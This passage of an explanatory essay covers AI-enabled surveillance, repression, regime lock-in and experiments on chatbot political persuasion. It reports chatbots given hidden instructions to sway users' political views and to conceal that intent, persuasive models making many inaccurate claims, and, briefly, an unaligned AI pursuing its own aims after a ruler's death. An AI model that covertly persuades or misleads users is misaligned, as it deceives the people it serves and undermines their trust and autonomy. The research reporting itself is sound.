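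The study also found enabling features in democracies as well as dictatorships. This is not very surprising, because the researchers were looking for such features and left those that restrain a government for later work. They examined only six systems, chosen partly because enough information about them was public in English, so the study cannot show how common the problem is. Amsterdam let outside evaluators test its system, learned that it performed worse than the existing process, and scrapped it, while the Xinjiang system is still expanding. The type of government may therefore have much more effect on whether a dangerous system can be removed than on whether one is built.

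### Data that governments can buy

Democracies can also avoid their own safeguards by spreading surveillance among many owners. Flock's customers include businesses and homeowners' associations, which own the data their cameras collect and face weaker oversight than the police. No single office can shut down the whole network, because none runs all of it. Sania and colleagues describe informal sharing agreements that let federal agents bypass state laws on number-plate data.

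The trade in personal data works similarly. Apps and advertisers collect people's locations, brokers sell them, and US agencies can buy them without a warrant. A 2023 report by the country's top intelligence office found that intelligence agencies routinely acquired "a significant amount" of Americans' personal data (CBS News, 2023). In March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel confirmed under oath that the FBI buys commercial data (FedScoop, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that this includes location data from online advertising, and that Patel's testimony reversed what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023. Senator Ron Wyden called the practice a violation of the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, while Senator Tom Cotton defended it as legitimate.

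The defence has some force, since it would be odd to forbid the police to look at data that any company can buy. But the police can arrest people, and the government can combine the data it buys with tax, immigration and criminal records, which companies rarely have. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Faiza Patel (2026) argues that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. These models make bulk data a greater threat because they can process what no analyst had time to read.

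Public scrutiny of these purchases is uneven. The intelligence agencies published their first report on them in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, points out that this widened the gap with federal law enforcement, which discloses less. In the same month, the immigration agency ICE awarded a disputed surveillance contract to the information company Thomson Reuters. Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*, traces the contract to a deal six years earlier that became a critical part of the Department of Homeland Security's surveillance.

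These purchases are documented, but they do not show that any agency has used the data to suppress dissent, and legislators can still intervene. In June 2026 the ATF, the US agency that polices firearms and explosives, cancelled a contract for tracking phones without a warrant after lawmakers objected (ABC News, *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns*, 2026). The same purchases would be far more dangerous under a government that ignored such objections.

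### Does surveillance actually reduce protest?

Digital repression is increasing worldwide, according to *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026), the introduction to a collection of essays from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The average score on its measure of repression, which covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Scores rose in China and Russia, but also in the United States, Argentina and Italy. The number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91.

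Feldstein and Joshi think AI is a big reason for this. It lets rulers act on a larger scale, faster and more efficiently, and as advanced models become cheaper to run, poorer states can afford them too. The scores cannot confirm this, however, because a government can shut down the internet or block a newspaper without AI.

An older study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to showing cause and effect. It matched reports of unrest in Chinese prefectures with local police purchases of facial-recognition AI. The data included 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. Police bought more AI in the quarter after unrest, so places with more unrest also had more AI, which made the effect of the AI hard to isolate.

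The economists solved this with the weather. When protests were breaking out elsewhere in China, some combinations of conditions such as thunder, rain and air pressure made local unrest more or less likely. The police could not control these conditions. So the researchers could ask whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more AI. Measuring everything in standard deviations, a common unit for how far a value lies from the average, they estimated:

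effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (AI bought earlier by police)

In a prefecture with average purchases, the effect was therefore 0.92. One standard deviation more AI reduced it by a quarter, to 0.69. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, and AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference, which makes it less likely that the reduction was simply due to these places being better run.

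The estimate is imprecise, and judging by its standard error, the true cut from AI alone could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The method also captures only unrest that depends on the weather, and people with a deep grievance may march in any conditions. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data predate the spread of language models, so the study is evidence about face recognition and does not show how well the newer methods in Ball's story would work.

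### The errors a dictator has to choose between

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that prediction has a weakness that better technology will not remove, which they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Any system that labels people as risky needs a threshold. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, whose anger can create new opponents, while a high one spares the innocent but misses real threats.

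The dilemma is worst when real opponents are rare. Suppose that a city has a million people and 1,000 of them are planning to organise against the government. With a low threshold, the system catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. With a high one, it catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.1%. (The figures are illustrative.)

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
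| Organisers caught | 900 | 500 |
| Organisers missed | 100 | 500 |
| Other people flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flagged people who are organisers | 8% | 33% |

Even a system that is wrong about only one ordinary person in a hundred would fill the prisons mostly with the wrong people.

Politics makes the errors worse. Citizens wear masks, use coded language and move to private chats. Local officials, whom Beijing judges on stability, have reason to prevent every gathering and to manipulate the figures they report. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect such a state to swing between tightening control and suddenly loosening it, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their example is the end of China's "zero covid" policy. Local officials enforced harsh lockdowns for nearly three years, until protests broke out across the country in November 2022. On 7 December Beijing announced its most sweeping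 relaxation of the rules.

This is an awkward example because a lockdown confines a whole district whether or not an algorithm has flagged anyone in it. The Communist Party also remained in power afterward, and being able to back down after a mistake may make a government more durable.

Anastasopoulos and Lian maintain that a ruler would still have to choose a threshold if the technology improved, but the trade-off between missing organisers and wrongly flagging other people would be less severe. In a population of one million that included 1,000 organisers, a better system that caught 90% of the organisers and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would catch 900 organisers and flag 999 other people. The police could also use AI to look more closely at everyone flagged, or call people to warn them instead of arresting them.

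The dilemma also depends on innocent people being able to make trouble for the ruler. In Xinjiang, the people police wrongly detain belong to a minority with little power over the government, so these mistakes pose little risk to it. The risk is greater when the mistakes affect the urban middle class, soldiers' families or party members. The dilemma therefore gives more reason to expect errors and policy reversals than to expect that a persecuted minority will be safe.

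The problem of dishonest officials is harder to solve with technology. A model trained on reports written to please superiors will reproduce the reports' distortions, and frightened officials have little reason to correct them. Rulers could replace some reports with cameras and sensors, but they would still need someone to tell them what people think in private.

### Activists with the same tools

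Feldstein and Joshi find some hope in opponents' ability to use new technology too. In Hungary, people exposed corruption and opened channels outside the state-controlled media, which helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones and social media accounts forced their leaders from office.

These cases show that a government with digital tools can still fall. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the technologies Feldstein and Joshi name in them are mostly phones and social media. Harvard's Ash Center says social movements have been relatively slow to adopt AI, while governments and companies have taken it up. In an essay promoted in the Journal of Democracy's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, Alex Gladstein argues that human-rights activists are now learning to use AI agents to reduce their disadvantage.

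Cheaper AI will not help governments and activists equally. A model can help a small group search leaked accounts or translate testimony, work that once needed a newsroom, but it cannot give the group access to police cameras or the population register. Activists therefore gain most where voters or courts can act on what they expose. In Hungary, for example, the opposition could still win an election. Where a government has closed those routes, it gains more than activists do because it has the data and the police.

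### How long is permanent?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, alongside human extinction. It draws on the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) calls such an outcome an unrecoverable dystopia. The paper argues that people can normally learn from a disaster and rebuild, but not if the disaster permanently takes away their ability to change course.

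A regime can last a long time without meeting this standard. A regime with a 1% chance of ending in any year will probably last for decades, but its chance of surviving for a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting that long, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.07% and keep it there.

Removing most of the dangers to a regime would not make it permanent. If succession, defection, revolt and foreign rivals each added half a percentage point to the yearly risk that a regime falls, making 2% in all, it would have even odds of lasting about 34 years. If AI removed three of these dangers completely, that would rise to about 138 years. This would be a catastrophe for everyone who lived under the regime, but the remaining danger would still end it eventually.

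In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least as long (he quoted the passage on Econlib in 2008). A highly simplified calculation in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* came out below 1%. The figures may be closer than they look, because Caplan's 5% is only about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly. Caplan acknowledged that his figure involved guesswork, and he published it long before today's AI existed. There are no past cases of such a regime on which to base either estimate.

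What history does offer is a list of reasons why tyrannies have ended, and AI would have to deal with each of them.

### Succession

Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they "did not last very long". The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and moved towards a market economy. In both countries the party stayed in power after the leader died, but his successors did not want to continue everything he had done.

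Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make the most detailed case that AI could prevent this kind of change. They list past sources of instability, including ageing and death, foreign intervention, and social or technological changes that favour new values. They argue that artificial general intelligence would let an institution preserve information, carry out its founder's intentions and prevent disruption.

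Preserving a record of a ruler's aims is the easiest part of making his rule permanent. A law or a will records only a little of what its writer wanted. According to a summary of *AGI and Lock-in*, artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve entire minds. One method would be whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. If that proved impossible, a ruler could leave an AI system trained to pursue his aims. Keeping several digital copies also protects against errors, because if one of three copies is corrupted, the other two can outvote it. If a given piece of data has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being corrupted in each copy, independently of the others, the chance that it is corrupted in at least two of the three is about 3 in a million. An institution could keep far more than three copies.

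Acting on a dead ruler's intentions in a world he never saw is much harder than preserving them. A system that applied his orders literally would make the mistake Wiener warned about with the monkey's paw, which grants wishes in ways the wisher never intended. A system that kept learning could interpret the orders sensibly, but its interpretation might slowly change. The ruler could have several copies of the system check each other's decisions, but copies that share a blind spot will all miss the same mistake. All of this assumes that developers have solved alignment. If they have not, the system would pursue its own aims after the ruler's death, and the result would be a loss of human control to AI rather than a continuation of his tyranny.

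In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky called the possibility of societies that stay stable for billions of years a weak point in his own argument about AI. He described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and said it was backed only by informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, not an in-depth technical report. Riedel later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, a fuller treatment of the subject. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises a later paper, William MacAskill lists several ways to make today's choices last, including institutions that AI enforces, a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings. He thinks it fairly likely that people will develop such mechanisms within our lifetimes, but says he is not very confident.

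Well before any of this is possible, AI could make an ordinary succession easier. A ruler who can monitor every general and minister can pick an heir with less fear that the others will contest the choice. But the heir would inherit the same tools and could use them differently, as Deng did with the party Mao left behind.

### Defection and revolt

Regimes also end when the people who carry out their orders stop obeying. If machines do the work of soldiers and police, fewer people can refuse, as the coup scenarios assume. Feldstein, in *Artificial intelligence and digital repression*, argues that AI already helps autocrats with this loyalty problem and makes surveillance cheaper. There is a modest sign of such a change in China, where Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

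So the police needed fewer people on patrol but still needed people to interpret the systems' output. A ruler who automates further comes to depend on a small group of engineers instead of many ordinary officers. A small group is easier to watch and pay, but each member can do more damage. An engineer could copy the surveillance data, sell access to a rival or secretly make the system serve somebody else. AI might eventually maintain itself without engineers, but the ruler would then have to trust it completely, because nobody would be left who could check it for him.

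There is more evidence that AI helps rulers against revolt than against any other danger, but the measured effect is limited. Cutting weather-driven protest by a quarter or a half does not make a regime permanent. Even if AI halved the yearly chance of a successful revolution, the average wait for one would only double. More advanced systems could be much more effective, particularly if they helped the authorities arrest organisers before they could gather a crowd.

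But surveillance also teaches people to hide what they think, so a ruler who seems to have everyone's support may not know how many people would join a protest once it started. In China, for example, protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to delete but whose meaning was clear to everyone who saw them. A future AI system might infer people's real views from their private behaviour, but it would have to do so accurately for people who have spent years learning to disguise them.

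### Foreign rivals

War has ended some of the worst tyrannies, and a regime that used AI to control its own people would still face other countries. Nuclear weapons already protect some dictatorships from invasion, but they do not stop citizens from comparing their lives with those of people abroad or a richer rival from pulling ahead in technology. To last a thousand years, a regime would have to win a decisive lead over every other state, join or create a world government, or exist in a world where all the other states were also tyrannies and left it alone.

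The other half of the Chinese study is evidence, at least in one industry, against the common hope that dictatorships will fall behind because they stifle invention. After a facial-recognition company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 48.6%, and many of these were for commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to begin exporting their products. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can strengthen each other, since police contracts pay for better AI, which in turn makes repression more effective.

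Facial recognition is a favourable case for this argument because the police want almost the same product as a shop or an airport, which is true of few other industries' inventions. A government that buys useful software from one industry may still hold back others by punishing people who publish bad news or challenge a well-connected company. The result makes it unsafe to assume that a dictatorship would lose a technological race, but it does not show that one would win.

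A world government would have no foreign rivals. Caplan warned that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes "could easily be paving the way" for totalitarianism. *Stable totalitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same worry about global cooperation to reduce other risks. The danger depends on what the international body controls. Inspectors who can visit data centres but have no army would be of little use to a tyrant. But an international agency that ran the world's only advanced AI, and could use it to enforce its decisions, would give whoever captured it power over every country.

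## How well can AI change people's minds in experiments?

Persuasion can let a government control people with less surveillance and fewer arrests, or let a politician who wins over enough voters take power without a coup. Researchers have tested how well AI persuades in experiments with well over 100,000 people. In a conversation of about ten minutes, a chatbot typically moves political opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale, and recent models are more persuasive than campaign advertisements or expert human persuaders. But most of the change fades within months, and a chatbot that slipped in political arguments during eight weeks of everyday use had very little effect.

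### How the experiments work

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. *Science* published the results in December 2025. Their three experiments followed the same basic steps:

1. Participants rate how far they agree with a political statement, from 0 to 100.
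2. A computer assigns each of them at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. In the treatment group, the AI argues for a position that the researchers have chosen. Participants must take at least two turns and may take up to ten. (On average they took seven, over nine minutes.) The control group has no persuasive conversation.
4. Everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the treatment group's average rating minus the control group's.

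Because people are assigned to the two groups at random, the groups should differ on average only in the conversation. Anything else that changes people's answers, such as a news story that week, affects both groups, so subtracting one group's result from the other's removes its effect.

If the control group ends at an average of 50 and the treatment group at 60, the effect is 10 percentage points. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five may have moved by 50 and the rest not at all, so the effect is not the percentage of people who changed sides. Other studies count how many people end up supporting a policy, which is closer to a vote, so a 10-point effect in one study may not be the same size as in another.

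### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The *Science* experiments varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the user.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message by it | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Training a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
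| The same method with leading companies' models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times the compute in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The second model in the table is a reward model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the user's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Training a chatbot only to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference.

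Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. With a reward model, a version of Llama that runs on modest hardware became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model like this and remove its safeguards, so the limits big companies place on their own chatbots will not stop a determined propagandist.

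Model size mattered less. Ten times the compute added 1.8 points among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but more compute brought no reliable gain among models that companies had trained in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the pooled trend predicts for a hundredfold rise in compute. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an earlier experiment with short written messages, also found that extra size helped less and less. A group therefore does not need the world's largest data centre to make a chatbot persuasive, though it might for some of the coup scenarios.

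Personalisation added no more than a point to the effect of any method in the *Science* experiments, although many people had expected it to be the main danger, particularly after the company Cambridge Analytica claimed to target voters by personality. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile worked significantly better.

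The personal information in the *Science* experiments was also limited to the participant's opinion, a short explanation of it, and nine facts such as age and political party. A chatbot that has read someone's messages for years would have far more information about them.

### Why facts persuade, and why many are wrong

Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, and telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked better than the others, including storytelling. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. So did deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners listen at length and exchange personal experiences.

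The team then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models.

To see whether the claims were true, the researchers had an AI system with web search rate 466,769 of them. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). Overall 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

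- With the instruction to use facts, the share of accurate claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%.
- That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.
- The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

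The errors were probably a by-product, since a model that has to keep producing claims may run out of accurate ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not make the models more persuasive once the total number of claims was taken into account. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

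Listeners are poor at spotting inaccurate claims. In a later set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no link between how many of a persuader's claims were wrong and whether people felt the persuader had lied. Inaccurate claims also left people feeling just as well informed as accurate ones.

Instructing a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, measured how many people came to share the chatbot's position on immigration or the minimum wage. The instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Those in which the chatbot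 suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, were associated with larger changes in opinion. The suggestions did not necessarily cause these changes, because chatbots may make them mainly to people who are already changing their minds.

### Voters before an election

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in *Nature*, reports experiments run before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

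Conversations with AI chatbots about Trump and Harris moved American voters by 2 to 3 points on average, and about a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points, probably because most voters had heard much less about psychedelics than about Trump and Harris.

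The effects on stated vote choice were larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Talking to an AI that supported Mark Carney, rather than one that supported his rival Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of Canadians who said they would vote for Carney by 8.4 percentage points. The same comparison gave 9.5 points for the Polish candidate Rafał Trzaskowski and 3.1 for Harris. These figures overstate the effect of either chatbot alone, because they compare two chatbots that supported opposing candidates. In the group that talked to the Harris chatbot, for example, her support rose by 2.1 points.

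Facts mattered here too. The share of participants who said they would vote for Poilievre was 7.2 percentage points higher after an ordinary conversation with the chatbot supporting him, but only 2.5 points higher when the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. Chen and colleagues point out that this instruction may make a model worse at conversation in general, in which case the comparison would overstate the importance of facts. Although the chatbots had instructions to stay truthful, those arguing for the right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

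Each participant heard from only one side. In a real campaign both sides could use chatbots, and much of the effect would cancel out if they reached equal numbers of voters with equally good models. Any advantage would go to whoever had better AI, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. So far the models have not been selective. Across the thousands of conversations in their two experiments, Chen and colleagues recorded only one in which a model declined to persuade.

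### AI against human experts

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that in early 2025, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were about as persuasive as campaign videos by human advocates. By August of that year, newer models were more persuasive than the videos. On immigration, they raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video.

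Videos can't respond to the viewer, so comparing AI with people is fairer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared AI models with five groups of human persuaders. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

| Human persuaders | How the researchers chose or prepared them | AI's lead (points) |
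|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | Representative of the UK population | 8.2 |
| 87 selected online workers | Roughly the best tenth of 1,154 in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median) | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in major competitions, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters | About eight hours of coaching on the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |

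The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims but were not clearly more persuasive.

Speed and length seem to explain the gap. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This shows that its advantage came from volume, though shortening a reply removes explanations and examples as well as facts. The advantage may be smaller in speech, where a listener can take in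 only a few words a second.

The team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. So a conversation with a chatbot can have a small effect that lasts for most of a year, but a campaign that wanted a larger lasting effect would have to keep talking to people.

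### From opinions to actions

People may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. This is less likely to fully explain an effect that lasts for months, but watching what people do is a better test. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. A short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

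The approach that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. Emphasizing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's opinions but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. A mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals and concrete plans for action, raised it the most, by 23.7 points. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effects on opinion and on signing were uncorrelated, though with so few combinations the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

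Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while behaviour changed mostly among existing supporters. An organisation could therefore use AI to get its supporters to act without changing anyone's mind. Elections often depend on turnout, and Lin and colleagues similarly found that talking to a chatbot that backed their candidate made Harris and Trump supporters say they were more likely to vote, especially those who had not been certain to vote.

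Signing a petition is a small commitment, and so were the donations in the contest with the canvassers, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

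### What would be left in a real campaign?

A simple calculation shows how much of a laboratory effect might survive outside. It starts with the trend among the models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in the same way:

gain in points = 1.83 × log₁₀(increase in compute)

Ten times the compute adds 1.8 points, and a hundred times adds 3.7. The researchers give an effect of 10.6 points for leading models of early 2025, so a hundredfold increase would bring it to 14.3. This estimate is generous, because the companies' own models showed no reliable gain from size.

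A campaign must also get people to talk to its chatbot. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues tried this with an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.88%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

| Step | 2025 model | 100 times the compute | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the laboratory | 10.6 | 14.3 | Measured; the second figure extends the trend |
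| People pay half as much attention, which halves the effect | 5.3 | 7.2 | Assumed |
| 40% of the effect is left after a month | 2.1 | 2.9 | Rounded from 36–42%, measured for GPT-4o |
| Average over everyone who saw the advertisement | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.88% had a conversation |

The campaign's main problem is finding people who will talk to its chatbot. A hundredfold increase in compute adds only 0.006 points to the audience's average opinion. Raising the share of people who talk to the chatbot from 0.88% to 2% would more than double the effect without any improvement in the model.

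Chen and colleagues similarly estimated that showing their advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, which would matter only in a very close race. They put the cost at $48 to $74 a vote, compared with $100 for video advertising. But this comparison assumes that chatbots are as persuasive in the real world as in the laboratory, while videos keep only 1% of their laboratory effect. The 12 experts they consulted gave a median estimate of 14% for videos. At that rate, video advertising would cost about $7 a vote, much less than chatbots.

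### Persuasion by a chatbot that people already use

A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience, and it could secretly instruct the chatbot to favour a policy whenever the subject came up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test the effect of this on 3,160 American voters.

Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the AI. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was instructed to do this only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

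The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects amount to a shift of about 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The true effect of the hidden persuasion on the vote could plausibly range from zero to almost 4 points.

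Openings to mention basic income were rare, even though the subject touches on work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across any mention of it. The team then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. People rarely talk to chatbots about politics in any case. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections.

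Rarity was only part of the explanation, because even among people who received the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. The reason may be that a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Hidden persuasion worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot that had secret instructions to praise it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

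Users whose chatbot had hidden instructions were more likely to find it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it less during the study. A company that tried harder to sway users would risk losing customers, and outside auditors could catch it by asking the same questions over time and comparing the answers.

This is the best evidence so far about ordinary use, but it covers only one cautious method on one issue. A company could also train its model to persuade, change which sources the model cites, or slant its answers the same way on hundreds of subjects. Even a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election if everyone who used the chatbot moved in the same direction.

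### Is this manipulation?

One test of manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. The voters in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and it still changed their minds. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may select the information they present. The warning cut the change in belief by 48%.

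So about half of the effect remained after the warning. The other half was not necessarily manipulation, because someone who learns that an adviser is picking facts to favor one side has good reason to discount even the true ones. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that suspicion of bias also made AI less persuasive in conversations about economic misconceptions.

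In a July 2026 experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a plain label for AI-generated content with a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade. Disclosing this intent made the chatbot less persuasive. A plain label omits the most important fact, which is what the chatbot has been told to achieve.

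Disclosure does not make a chatbot's claims accurate. Rational persuasion requires honest arguments, and a chatbot that gets nearly a third of its claims wrong does not meet that standard, even if its users are grateful for the information. Bengio and colleagues say researchers do not yet know whether AI is as good at convincing people of false claims as it is of true ones.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the changes in opinion that chatbots produce with those in deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss an issue in depth before they answer. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction as such a discussion, its influence is easier to defend. However, the comparison is only as fair as the poll, because someone has to choose what information the citizens receive.

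## How much is AI used to manipulate the public today?

Governments, political operators and private firms now regularly use AI in influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert campaigns to shift public opinion or behaviour. Most of the campaigns that investigators have caught reached few real people. The main exceptions spread their material through a radio station, a state broadcaster or unsuspecting journalists. There is very little evidence about how many people's minds these campaigns changed.

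A campaign can flood the public with content, fake agreement by running many accounts that seem to belong to unconnected people, or slant the answers of chatbots that people consult. One operation may combine these methods, but they fail for different reasons. The content may go unnoticed, people may realize that the accounts are fake, or users may notice that their chatbot has changed.

### How investigators measure reach

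OpenAI and Anthropic can see what people do with their models. They rate the influence campaigns they find on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. In Category One, content stays in one community on one platform. In Category Two, it appears on several platforms, but hardly anyone outside the campaign responds. Category Three requires some sign of a real audience, and the higher categories require wider exposure, such as coverage in established media or an effect on policy. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category Two.

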